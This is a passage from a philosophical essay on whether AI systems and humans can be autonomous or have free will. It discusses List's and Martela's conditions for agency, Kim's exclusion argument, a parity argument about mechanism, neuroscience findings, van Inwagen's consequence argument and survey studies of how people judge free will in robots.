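- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to what it does.

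A person who plans a crime normally meets all three conditions, while a sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp does not. The conditions do not require consciousness. They also do not require the agent to choose its goals, so they are weaker than goal autonomy, though they are stronger than operational independence. Meeting them is not enough for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought. The free agent is the whole system, so looking for free will in a laptop is as much a mistake as looking for it in a brain considered only as an organ.

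List recommends attributing free will to a system only if treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour better than not doing so. A thermostat fails this test because a description of its mechanism explains everything it does. He thinks a chess computer also fails, since one can describe it as a device that maps each board position to a single next position.

This verdict on the chess computer is less secure. Chess has too many positions for anyone to write out the whole map, so the practical way to specify it is to say that the program picks the move with the best score. List concedes in a footnote that someone who has to mention the scores may still be using the language of choice.

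### Language-model agents

List concludes that present AI systems have free will to the extent that the three conditions best explain what they do. He thinks there are good reasons to regard many systems as agents with beliefs and desires. But he takes seriously the objection that a language model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. In reply, he cites an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text, so training could produce them as a by-product. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and dates. He does not think it matters that many AI systems act only when prompted, since a hibernating animal is also inactive for long periods.

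Martela (2025) goes further in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applying Dennett's stance and List's conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the ability to carry out plans. Mindplex's *AI agents show signs of free will* identifies his two cases as Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional drone with abilities like those of modern unmanned aircraft. According to The Debrief, he found that both seem to meet all three conditions. He added that people need to assume the latest agents have free will "if we want to understand how they work" and predict them.

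Spitenik's abilities are stipulated, so it can clarify what the conditions mean but cannot show that any existing drone meets them. Voyager is better evidence, but the claim that people need to assume it has free will is partly empirical. Testing that claim would mean comparing predictions based on Voyager's goals and beliefs with predictions based only on its program, its instructions and the text it has received. Martela attributes "functional" free will to these agents, which is a claim about how best to explain their behaviour. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he also says that developers pass on their own moral convictions to AI and so need to know moral philosophy.

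The table applies the three accounts to the test cases.

| | Thermostat | Chess program | Language-model agent | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: an intentional system | Yes, in a rudimentary way | Yes | Yes, if beliefs and goals predict it well | Yes |
| Hooker and Kim: acts autonomously | No | Doubtful: it has scores but offers no reasons | Only if coherent reasons really explain what it does | Yes, but not when hiccuping |
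| List: has free will | No | No | Perhaps; Martela says yes of the agents he examined | Normally yes |

### Open alternatives in a deterministic system

A deterministic system seems unable to meet the condition about alternatives, because its present state allows only one future. Compatibilists who want to keep the ability to do otherwise have often denied that the past or the laws of nature are fixed. *No Easy Compatibilism* reports that many philosophers find this too much to accept. List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, tries to avoid this denial by distinguishing two levels of description. The physical level specifies every particle, while the agential level specifies only beliefs, goals, options and the like, so many physical states can correspond to one agential state.

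A small example shows how this works. Suppose a woman called Mia is deciding between tea and coffee, and her body and surroundings can be in four exact physical states, or microstates. The laws of nature say that

1 → 3 and 2 → 4,

without exception. Microstates 1 and 2 differ only in the position of a few molecules, and in both of them Mia is thirsty and undecided. Call this agential state U. In microstate 3 she has chosen tea (T), and in microstate 4 she has chosen coffee (C). At the agential level, therefore,

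U → T or U → C.

Each microstate has exactly one successor, but U has two. This requires nothing supernatural, since every agential state still depends on a physical one. In *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, Wright (2022), a critic of List's view, accepts that a system can be deterministic at the lower level and indeterministic at the higher one in this way.

List argues that the agential level is the right one for questions about what people can do. He draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who observed that "can" always means "can, in view of something". A traveller can get from London to Paris by plane, train or bus in view of the available transport, but perhaps only by bus in view of her bank balance. List thinks that when a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, she means in view of the murderer's capacities as an agent, not the position of every atom.

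Information about the past can close these alternatives again. In List's formal model, a future is possible for an agent if it is consistent with her whole agential history up to that moment, not just her present state. Suppose microstate 1 always comes from microstate 5, in which Mia remembers that coffee kept her awake last night, and microstate 2 always comes from microstate 6, in which she has no such memory. Even if she has stopped thinking about it by the time she reaches U, her history leaves her only one option, because the first history leads only to tea and the second only to coffee. Both options stay open only if 5 and 6 also correspond to a single agential state. In this example, Mia's freedom depends on a physical difference that has not yet shown up in her thoughts, her behaviour or her visible surroundings.

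List accepts that a fully deterministic psychology would refute his view. He thinks such a psychology is unlikely, because factors such as genes and upbringing explain only part of the variation in how people behave.

### Whether the branching is only ignorance

One reply is that Mia's future only looks open because the description leaves something out. Jesús Zamora makes this point in a comment on *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List's less technical account of his view on The Brains Blog. A weather report could list the temperature, pressure and wind speed over every square metre of the Earth and still not settle whether it will rain tomorrow. Zamora thinks this shows that the report is incomplete, not that the atmosphere has several real futures.

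Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, develops a similar objection with probabilities. His model has three possible starting microstates. With his figures, Mia starts in microstate 1 with probability 0.3 and in microstate 2 with probability 0.5. The remaining 0.2 belongs to a microstate in which she isn't deciding about drinks at all. Given that she is in U, the probability that she chooses tea is

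P(T | U) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375,

and the probability of coffee is 0.625. Both options appear open. But Mia actually starts in one particular microstate. If it is microstate 1, its probability is 1, and so P(T | U) = 1. Gebharter argues that the intermediate figures make sense only if they express uncertainty about where she started. In that case the model shows at most that people can feel free in a deterministic world.

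List has three replies. First, he argues that scientists should treat a higher-level feature as real if their best explanations at that level require it. Second, higher-level determinism means, by definition, that one higher-level state fixes the next, so pointing to the microstate only restates that the lower level is deterministic. Third, there may be no lowest level. He and Marcus Pivato described a hypothetical but consistent world with endless levels that alternate between deterministic and indeterministic. In that world, it would make no sense to ask whether the world as a whole is deterministic.

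The second reply is correct but limited. Someone who knew Mia's exact microstate could predict her choice, but U would still have two possible successors because U is defined without the microstate, so "ignorance" is not quite the right word. Both sides agree about everything that happens in the example but disagree about what to hold fixed when asking what Mia can do. The endless levels don't help settle this, since nobody knows whether our world has them.

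Wright argues that the theories List relies on, such as decision theory, attribute options to people to explain their choices, not to determine when blame is fair. Someone who worries that determinism makes blame unfair can accept that decision theory needs options and still worry.

The weather is also a problem for List, because it branches at the meteorological level just as Mia does at the agential level. List can answer that the atmosphere is not an agent and that having options is different from being random. But Mia's reasons are the same in microstates 1 and 2, so they do not explain why she chose tea rather than coffee. Her intention to drink tea can control her hand, but the intention came from U, and her reasons did not settle which intention she would form. List replies to this kind of objection by distinguishing what an agent can do from what she has reason to do. On this view,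 Martin Luther could have withdrawn his criticism of the Church, but only refusing was consistent with his values. This explains why the refusal was Luther's own, but not what he gained from having a possible future in which he betrayed his values.

Suppose an online shop's language-model agent approves a refund if the customer's message contains a certain comma and refuses it otherwise. If a description of the agent's beliefs and goals leaves out the comma, both decisions are open to it in List's sense. Most people would call this a defect rather than a choice, and such inconsistency also makes people doubt whether the agent has stable beliefs. The same sensitivity can therefore help a system meet the condition about alternatives while giving a reason to doubt that it meets the condition about agency.

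### Whether the parts do all the causal work

The remaining condition, causal control, faces a well-known objection from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim (a different Kim from Hooker's co-author). Suppose a committee member intends to vote yes and raises her arm. Kim's exclusion argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Her arm's movement has a sufficient physical cause, a state of her brain.
2. Her intention depends on that brain state but is not identical with it.
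3. An event does not normally have two separate sufficient causes.
4. Therefore her intention did not cause her arm to rise.

If this is right, the brain cells cause all of the behavior, and the higher level depends on them but causes nothing, like the shadow of a moving car.

List answers with an account of causation that he developed with Peter Menzies. It resembles the interventionist approach of the philosopher James Woodward. Interventionists say, roughly, that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. On List's version, an intention causes an action if the person would not have acted without the intention, and would still have acted with the same intention in slightly different circumstances.

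Suppose three brain states, N₁, N₂ and N₃, could each have realised the intention to vote yes, and the committee member was in N₁. If she had not had the intention, her arm would have stayed down. But if she had not been in N₁, she might well have been in N₂ or N₃, and her arm would still have gone up. The intention therefore passes the test, while N₁ fails it because it is too specific. This fits the way people influence each other, since someone who wants her to vote no will give her an argument rather than try to alter her neurons directly.

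A defender of Kim can reply that this changes the meaning of "cause". N₁ may not have made the difference, but it sent the signals that moved the muscles, and on this view the intention contributed nothing more. Metaphysicians disagree about whether causing an effect means making a difference to it or producing it, and examples about AI will not settle that dispute. But when people ask whether someone controls her actions, they usually want to know what would have happened if she had intended something else, and List answers that question.

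Machines also meet the account's condition for causal control rather easily. If the shop's manager raises the refund limit from £50 to £100, the agent will probably approve larger refunds, while a tiny change to one of its billions of parameters will usually make no difference. The best explanation of its decisions may therefore refer to the goal it is following, even though the manager set that goal. A thermostat's temperature setting makes a difference to the heating in the same way, so List needs his other conditions to exclude thermostats.

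Kim was writing about human minds, so his argument can't support denying autonomy only to machines. If a machine's goals cause nothing because its physical parts already cause everything it does, then a person's intentions cause nothing either, unless human intentions can act on the body in some way that physics does not cover.

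## The argument that human cognition is mechanistic too

Arguments from physical mechanism rarely stop at machines, and Kim's was about human minds from the start. The parity argument turns this into an objection to the mechanistic definition of autonomy:

1. If parts that follow fixed rules wholly produce a system's behaviour, the system is not autonomous.
2. Parts that follow fixed rules wholly produce the behaviour of every human being.
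3. Therefore no human being is autonomous.
4. But some human beings are autonomous.
5. Therefore, if line 2 is true, the definition in line 1 is false.

"Rules" here means laws of nature or fixed operations, not instructions.

Lines 1 to 3 are enough to show that the mechanistic definition cannot separate humans from machines. Anyone who accepts the definition and the premise about humans must reach the same verdict on humans and machines, even if that verdict is that nobody is autonomous. Refuting the definition also requires line 4, the ordinary belief that at least some people govern themselves.

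### What the argument leaves open

The parity argument removes one reason for denying that machines are autonomous, but it gives no reason to think that they are. Whales show that an animal can live in the sea and be a mammal, but they don't show that herring are mammals. Similarly, some mechanisms might be autonomous even though a thermostat is not. Arguing that a language-model agent is autonomous would require evidence about that agent, for instance that it chooses among independent goals or acts on standards it accepts.

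Humans and machines may also differ in ways unrelated to mechanism. Covrigaru and Lindsay count "freedom from programming" as a sign of autonomy. By this criterion, other creatures can affect an autonomous system's structure only indirectly, by stimulating its senses, as when they teach it. A developer, by contrast, can change a language model's parameters directly. Drugs and brain surgery are partial exceptions for humans, so the difference may be one of degree.

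*Beyond Personhood* (2024) makes a similar point about moral agency. It allows that AI systems, like humans, may reasonably count as mechanistic agents, meaning that their agency depends on what they can do in the world. But it objects that recent work often goes on to treat AI systems as human-like moral agents. It argues that, on the mechanistic view, a system is a moral agent only if people can hold it responsible, and that people cannot hold AI systems responsible. "Mechanistic" here refers to function, not to the lawful working of physical parts, but the objection applies in both senses because two systems can both be mechanisms even if only one of them is a suitable target for blame.

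The philosopher Fabio Tollon thinks that the word "autonomy" unnecessarily complicates the debate about artificial agents. Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman argued in 2014 that designers' intentions determine what an artificial system can do, whereas nothing determines human action in that way. They reserved moral autonomy, the capacity to choose freely how one acts, for humans. In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon objects that this brings the whole free-will debate into the discussion of machines. To know whether moral autonomy separates people from machines, we would first have to settle whether people have free will, which philosophers have failed to do for centuries.

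### Evidence that the brain is a mechanism

The premise that rule-following parts *wholly* produce the behaviour of *every* human being is a very strong claim. No single experiment could establish it, and the evidence for it comes from studies at very different scales.

The best-understood part is the nerve impulse. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the impulse in the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which is thick enough to hold an electrode. They fixed the voltage across the fibre's membrane at one level after another and measured the current that flowed at each. Their main equation is

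C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L).

V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current the experimenter injects. The remaining terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak current. Each g is the maximum conductance for that current, meaning how easily it can flow at most, and each E is the voltage at which it stops. The variables m, h and n range from 0 to 1, describe how far the membrane's gates are open, and change at rates that depend on V.

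A nerve impulse begins when a small rise in voltage opens some sodium gates. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more gates. A moment later the sodium gates shut, potassium flows out and the voltage falls again. Hodgkin and Huxley calculated that an impulse should travel along the fibre at 18.8 metres per second. They measured 21.2 metres per second, so the prediction was about 11% too low.

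They had fitted the equations for the gates to their own recordings, but not to the speed of the impulse, so predicting that speed was a real test. The test covered only one kind of fibre in one animal, though. A human brain has roughly 86 billion nerve cells of many kinds, and an equation for the impulse does not explain why a particular cell received the signal that made it fire.

Work on the fruit fly comes closer to explaining behaviour. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the brain of an adult fly from its connectome, a map of more than 125,000 nerve cells and about 50 million connections. Each simulated cell added up its incoming signals, gradually lost charge, and fired when the total reached a threshold. The researchers set each connection's strength by counting the contacts between the two cells, and did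 not train the model to behave like a fly. They used predictions of each cell's chemical messenger to decide whether it excited or inhibited its neighbours.

When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing cells, activity spread to a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, the tube it feeds with. The model also predicted which other cells would drive that motor neuron, and the researchers tested these predictions by activating the cells with light in living flies. They also used the model to identify a small circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese and colleagues (2025) later simulated the fly's nerve cord, its counterpart of the spinal cord, and traced a rhythm suited to walking to a core circuit of three cells.

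These simulations explain parts of feeding, grooming and walking, but a fly does much more than that. The 2024 model leaves out hormones, learning and the shapes of the cells, and it starts with no nerve cells firing, which never happens in a living fly. The wiring predicts an impressive amount without these details. But the human brain has nearly 700,000 times as many nerve cells as the mapped fly brain, and nobody has a complete map of it.

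Experiments on human choice are more famous, but they bear less directly on the premise. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked a handful of students to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it. The students watched a spot of light that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and afterwards reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity, which the researchers averaged over 40 movements. In unplanned movements, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle moved, but the students' reports placed the urge only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain begins a voluntary act unconsciously, though he thought a person could still consciously veto it at the last moment.

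Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed a different explanation in 2012. They modelled the activity x that leads up to a movement as

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

I is a weak, steady input from the instruction to move at some point. The term kx makes activity decay, ξ is a new random number at each time step Δt, and c sets the size of the fluctuations. The person moves when x crosses a threshold. Because x drifts up and down slowly, it is usually already high just before it crosses. A researcher who aligns many trials at the moment of crossing and averages backwards will therefore find a gradual rise, even though no decision occurred when the rise began. On this account, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to the time at which people report the urge.

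Schurger's model weakens Libet's evidence that conscious decisions arrive too late, but it does not weaken the premise that human cognition is mechanistic, since an accumulator with a threshold is as mechanistic as anything Libet proposed. The premise could still be correct even if Libet had found that the urge came before the brain activity, because nerve cells may produce the urge too. Participants in both studies had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, so the results reveal little about decisions such as choosing a career. In a 2008 brain-imaging study, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues could predict several seconds ahead which of two buttons a person would press, but they were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

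The case that human cognition is mechanistic is mainly inductive. Physiologists have found that every nerve process they have examined closely follows ordinary physics and chemistry, and they have found no cell that departs from them. Covrigaru and Lindsay treat mechanism as the standard scientific view but concede that many scientists, and most other people, reject it.

### Denying the premise about humans

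Samuel rejected the premise. He thought that anyone who credited machines with a will had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and "man's actions are as mechanical as the machine's" (quoted from the abridged version in Today in Science History).

Samuel's second alternative claims both that human will is an illusion and that human actions are as mechanical as a machine's. The second claim doesn't obviously imply the first, since compatibilists think a person's will can be real even if her actions are mechanical. Samuel needed an argument that a mechanical will would be an illusion, and the passage does not contain one.

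The American philosopher Norman Malcolm made such an argument in his 1968 article *The Conceivability of Mechanism*. According to Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Malcolm's Argument*, he took mechanism to mean that a theory of the nervous system could explain and predict every bodily movement except those caused by outside forces, including the movements involved in hailing a taxi or writing an essay. The body would be as complete a causal system as a petrol engine.

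Malcolm imagined a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto a roof. There seem to be two explanations of what the man does:

- He wanted his hat and believed he had to climb the ladder to get it. Anyone who has such a want and such a belief will climb, if nothing interferes.
- His nervous system was in a certain state. Whenever a nervous system of that structure is in that state, the body makes these movements.

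According to Malcolm, the general principle behind the first explanation cannot fail to hold, because it is part of what wanting something means. The law behind the second could have been false, since nerve cells could have worked differently. He then asked whether the neural law might be the more basic of the two. He called one law more basic than another if the second depends on the first but not the reverse. For example, people get hungry after many hours without food, but only because their cells are starving, and starving cells would make them hungry however recently they had eaten. The law about cells is therefore more basic. He argued that the neural law is not more basic in this sense, because a principle that cannot fail cannot depend on a law that could have been false.

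He concluded that the two explanations are incompatible. If the neural theory is complete, the man's limbs would have moved as they did whatever he wanted, so his intentions caused nothing. Work from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi applies the same reasoning to machines. It argues that an action is autonomous only if it is explained by the agent's goals and beliefs, and that no machine acts autonomously because all machine behaviour can be fully explained by mechanism. If human behaviour also has a complete neural explanation, no person acts autonomously either.

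Malcolm also argued that nobody can coherently assert mechanism. Asserting something is an intentional act, so if mechanism excludes intentional action, nobody could sincerely assert mechanism if it were true. But mechanism could still be true, just as "nobody is speaking" is often true even though nobody can truthfully say it aloud.

Daniel Dennett replied in *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973) that mechanistic explanations do not compete with explanations that cite reasons. A chess computer's circuits and the threat to its queen can both explain the same move. Dennett accepted that people sometimes stop reasoning with someone and treat him as a mechanism, as a doctor does with a patient having a seizure. But they do this because the person has stopped responding rationally, and learning that a rational person has a nervous system is not a reason to treat him the same way.

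Malcolm's argument also has a gap. A poison by definition harms people who take enough of it, whereas the law that arsenic damages cells is contingent. Toxicologists can still use that law to explain why arsenic is a poison and why it killed a particular victim, and their explanation doesn't compete with the coroner's finding that she died of poisoning. Similarly, Malcolm's principle about wants covers what someone will do if he has a certain want, but leaves open what having the want consists in. If it consists in a brain state, then without the want the man's brain would have been in a different state, and he would probably have left the hat on the roof.

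Someone can still deny the premise without Malcolm's argument, for example by holding that an immaterial soul acts on the brain. This view lets them keep the mechanistic definition and still count humans as autonomous. But it implies that some events in the brain do not follow from physical causes in the usual way, and neuroscientists have not found any such events.

### Accepting that nobody is autonomous

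Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument is the best case for accepting the parity argument's intermediate conclusion that no human is autonomous. In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), he argued that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the distant past. Since we have no choice about either, he concluded, we would have no choice about our acts.

In one of his formal versions, Np means that p is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p is true. The symbol □ means "it is logically necessary that". He used two rules:

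- Rule α: from □p, infer Np.
- Rule β: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Let P describe the complete state of the world long before there were people, and let L be all the laws of nature. Let A be the statement that Rosa signs a lease this afternoon. The argument then runs:

1. □((P ∧ L) → A), if determinism is true
2. □(P → (L → A)), from line 1 by logic
3. N(P → (L → A)), from line 2 by rule α
4. NP, because nobody has a choice about the distant past
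5. N(L → A), from lines 3 and 4 by rule β
6. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws of nature
7. NA, from lines 5 and 6 by rule β

Rosa therefore has no choice about signing. The derivation doesn't refer to brains or circuits, so it would apply equally to a robot that signed the lease for her.

Thomas McKay and David Johnson gave a counterexample to the rules in 1996. Suppose Rosa has a coin in her pocket and never tosses it. She can't control how a coin falls, so she has no choice about the fact that it doesn't land heads, and no choice about the fact that it doesn't land tails. Rules α and β together then imply that she has no choice about the fact that it lands neither heads nor tails. But she does have a choice about that, because she could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and repaired the argument with a stricter definition of N.

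Other critics deny that we have no power over the laws of nature in the relevant sense. David Lewis argued in 1981 that Rosa may be able to refuse to sign even if determinism is true. If she had refused, something contrary to the actual laws would have happened, but her refusal would neither have broken a law nor caused anything that did. Lewis denies that she could break a law herself, for example by throwing a stone faster than light. Van Inwagen's defenders find the ability Lewis grants her almost as incredible as the one he denies. List avoids the dispute by holding that we should not hold the physical-level past and laws fixed when asking what an agent can do.

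The consequence argument supports a definition that mentions determinism more than it supports the mechanistic definition, which also excludes systems whose parts work partly by chance. Van Inwagen believes that people have free will, and he concluded that determinism is false. He wrote that if science showed determinism to be true, he would give up a premise of his argument, probably rule β, before he gave up free will. This resembles the parity argument, since he too is more certain that people act freely than he is of the principle that would rule it out.

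Fisher applied incompatibilism to AI. Boden and the philosopher Aaron Sloman had independently claimed that AI would help people understand how free action is compatible with scientific knowledge. According to Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Fisher's Argument*, Fisher granted that computers might come to plan and act purposefully, but thought this would not help reconcile free action with science. He held that explaining an action means bringing it under a causal law, and that causal laws leave the agent no possibility of doing otherwise. He overlooked probabilistic laws, which scientists routinely use in explanations.

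Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi classes Fisher as a hard determinist, an incompatibilist who thinks that determinism is true. On its reconstruction, he argues that a machine can act freely only if a human can, and that no machine can because determinism is true and prevents humans from acting freely. This argument compares humans and machines in the opposite direction from the parity argument, and it has every problem that the case against human freedom has.

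In *Living without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom argues that people lack the control they would need to deserve blame or praise, even if determinism is false, because chance in nature would not give them that control. His best-known argument compares ordinary people with people whom scientists have manipulated. He thinks people without this control still deliberate, respond to reasons and form ties with each other. In his view, society may also detain a dangerous criminal for the same kind of reason that it quarantines someone with an infectious disease, without claiming that the criminal deserves to suffer.

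Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist at Stanford, reaches a more sweeping conclusion from biology. In *Determined* (2023), he traces an action back to brain activity a second earlier, then to the day's hormones, and then to adolescence, childhood, genes and culture. He challenges believers in free will to show him a neuron that fired independently of this history. Compatibilists never claimed that such a neuron exists, so his challenge works only against people who already agree that free will requires one. Pereboom addresses the compatibilists' accounts of control and argues that the control they describe is not enough for deserved blame.

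If nobody is autonomous, the statement "no AI system is autonomous" is true but uninformative, since the same is true of the system's users. A hospital would still need to distinguish a patient who thought over an operation and agreed to it from one who nodded under sedation, and it would need a word other than "autonomous" for that difference. People could then ask whether a machine's choices might resemble the first patient's, which is much of what they wanted to know when they asked whether it was autonomous.

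### Rejecting the definition

Most compatibilists keep the word "autonomous" for something like the first patient's condition, and so reject the mechanistic definition. In one influential account, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person is morally responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism of her own that is moderately responsive to reasons. Someone who stays at home to finish a book would leave if the house caught fire. Someone with severe agoraphobia might not, and in that case his staying shows little responsiveness to reasons. Both have brains that obey the laws of physics, so the account distinguishes between them by their responsiveness to reasons rather than by whether their behavior is mechanistic.

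It also suggests a test for machines. The shop's refund agent is responsive to reasons if it would refuse a refund after learning that the receipt was forged, and less so if the customer's punctuation could change its decision. Passing this test would not be enough to make it responsible, since Fischer and Ravizza also require agents to "take ownership" of their mechanisms.

Hooker and Kim reject the compromise of counting an action as autonomous if an internal process of reasoning caused it. This does not escape determinism, they argue, because the reasoning is as determined as everything else. Their own view is that one action can have both causes and reasons. They trace this view to Kant, who placed human beings both in the natural order of cause and effect and in a "noumenal" world of thought. They do not think anyone has to accept two worlds, because they need only a criterion for telling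 agents from other things.

The independence that people associate with autonomy also needs a more modest definition. Covrigaru and Lindsay note that, on the standard scientific view, every event influences a physical system to some degree, however remote, so neither people nor machines can be completely independent of their surroundings. They suggest that independence consists partly in selective attention, the ability to choose when and where to take in information. A student who can read on a noisy train has some of this ability, but so do many ordinary programs, which ignore the keyboard at some times and not at others. Covrigaru and Lindsay therefore do not think selective attention is enough.

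Sanchis doesn't mention mechanism, but his point that humans do not fully control their internal states or actions leads to a similar result. A person can't decide to stop digesting lunch, and may be unable to stop worrying about an exam. But Sanchis thinks nobody can seriously question that humans have partial autonomy, so he concludes that it is a mistake to treat autonomy as a property of the whole agent. His network-travelling program, for example, is autonomous in its movement but not in its perception, where it has only one policy and so nothing to choose. HIIG's essay goes further and calls "autonomous system" strictly speaking a misnomer, because nothing is fully self-sufficient or self-directed. It treats autonomy as an effect of relations between people, rules and technology.

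Sanchis's version of the parity argument is easier to accept than the original, because everyone knows from experience that self-control has limits. But it also proves less, because a critic can agree that humans have only partial control and still say that machines have none.

### What people say about determinism and robots

Line 4 of the parity argument, that some human beings are autonomous, relies on the ordinary use of the word. That claim would lose much of its appeal if people called each other free only because they assumed that human choices have no physical causes. Philosophers have often claimed to know whether people assume this, and since the early 2000s experimental philosophers have surveyed people to find out, though usually about free will and responsibility rather than autonomy.

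Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005), in *Surveying Freedom*, gave undergraduates a story about a future supercomputer that deduces future events from all the laws of nature and the current state of everything in the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it predicts that he will rob a bank at six o'clock one evening in 2195, and he does. Other participants read versions in which Jeremy saves a child from a burning building or goes jogging. The story avoids the word "determinism" because pilot surveys had shown that many people take it to mean the opposite of free will.

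| Participants who agreed that Jeremy | Robs the bank | Saves the child | Goes jogging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts of his own free will | 76% | 68% | 79% |
| Is morally blameworthy or praiseworthy | 83% | 88% | Not asked |
| Could have chosen not to do it | 67% | 38% | 43% |

Separate groups answered the questions about free will and responsibility, so participants were not just trying to be consistent. *Experimental Philosophy and the Compatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, a survey of the field, reports that 395 people read the supercomputer story. The last row of the table counts against the view that the ordinary idea of freedom always includes an ability to do otherwise. Most participants thought Jeremy saved the child freely, but most of those asked said he could not have chosen not to.

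The researchers acknowledged a weakness in these results, which is that most participants thought such a supercomputer impossible and had to suspend disbelief to answer. A follow-up paper, *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2006), challenged the claim that most people naturally find free will and determinism incompatible. Across the group's three ways of describing determinism, a majority of participants, typically 65% to 85%, said that the agents were free and responsible.

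Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, found that people judged responsibility differently when asked an abstract question than when asked about a specific person. They described Universe A, in which earlier events completely cause everything, including human decisions, and Universe B, in which earlier events do not completely cause human decisions. About 90% of participants thought our universe was more like B. When the researchers asked one group whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, 86% said no. Another group read about a man in Universe A who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary, and 72% of them said he was fully responsible.

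Emotional content seemed to affect people's answers. In a further experiment, 64% of participants held a rapist in the deterministic universe fully responsible, but only 23% said the same of a man who cheated on his taxes. Nichols and Knobe suggested that strong emotion may distort people's judgment of concrete cases. This explains the supercomputer results poorly, since 79% said Jeremy went jogging freely, and jogging gives people no reason to be angry. Nichols (2011), in *Experimental philosophy and the problem of free will*, reports that people in diverse cultures reject determinism, but that their answers about responsibility conflict in the same way.

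One explanation is that people misunderstand determinism. Dylan Murray and Eddy Nahmias argued in 2014 that many participants take it to mean that people's thoughts and wishes make no difference to what they do, an idea they called bypassing. Determinism does not imply this, because a wish can be one of the causes through which the past produces an action. Malcolm thought a complete neural theory would imply it, so participants who misread determinism this way share his worry.

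For the parity argument, opinions about mechanism matter more than opinions about determinism. *Determinism vs. Reductionism* (2006) proposes that certain reductionistic or mechanistic descriptions of decisions trouble people, while determinism as such does not. Such people might resist calling someone free if a scientist had described that person's choices entirely in terms of neurons. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* gives some contrary evidence, from a study about an imaginary brain scanner that predicts every decision. If ordinary people believed in a self that transcends the brain, most should say that nobody could build the scanner and that it would rule out free will if it existed, but neither answer won a majority.

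More recent work casts doubt on how well these surveys measure settled opinions. *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* lists many studies on each side. In a comment on The Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), Sam Murray reports that he and two colleagues found that participants gave inconsistent answers about determinism. The surveys therefore give line 4 modest support. Many people will call someone free after reading that the person's world is deterministic, but they may not have fully understood what they read, and most of the early participants were American students.

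Researchers have tested whether people apply the same standard to robots. In 2015, Joshua Shepherd asked participants to imagine robots that look, talk and act just like humans. One of them, Sal, finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. Participants who read that the robots were conscious tended to call Sal free and responsible, while those who read that the robots lacked consciousness tended not to.

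In their 2020 chapter *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall followed this up with students in Georgia. In the first experiment, with a final sample of 324, participants attributed less free will to human-like robots than to humans described as behaving identically. Some read that the robots had learned from experience and others that programmers had supplied everything in advance, but this had no discernible effect on their answers. If people denied robots free will because someone had programmed their behaviour, the learning robots should have scored higher, unless participants assumed that all robots are pre-programmed regardless of the story.

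The second experiment, with a final sample of 278, varied whether the robots were conscious. Participants attributed somewhat more free will to the conscious robots, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.05), and their attributions of moral responsibility did not differ significantly. The effect on free will seemed to depend on whether participants thought the robots could feel emotions, including guilt and pride. Nahmias and colleagues propose that nothing can really matter to a creature that feels nothing, so such a creature lacks something that free choice requires. The influence may also run the other way, since the abstract of *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (2020) reports that describing an agent's behaviour as deterministic changed how much consciousness people ascribed to it.

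In another of their bank-hacking experiments, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when the two performed the same action. According to the parity argument, participants could not justify this judgment just by saying that the AI is a mechanism, unless they also think that the human is not. The argument does not show that their judgment was wrong, because they may have been responding to a difference in feeling, understanding or accountability.

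## Whether chance or unpredictability makes the difference

Someone who accepts the parity argument can still amend the mechanistic definition to say that a mechanism lacks autonomy only if its behaviour is determined, or only if someone can predict it. Humans would then be autonomous because nothing settles their choices in advance, or because nobody can foresee them. Chance and unpredictability are different properties, as radium and the double pendulum show, so each amendment needs its own evidence.

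Schroeder (2020), in *Autonomy and the Perspectives of Its Artificial Implementation*, observes that people usually define autonomy as the absence of outside causes, physical determination, coercion or control. He wants a positive definition instead, partly because a negative one gives engineers little guidance about what to build.

### Kane's account of undetermined choices

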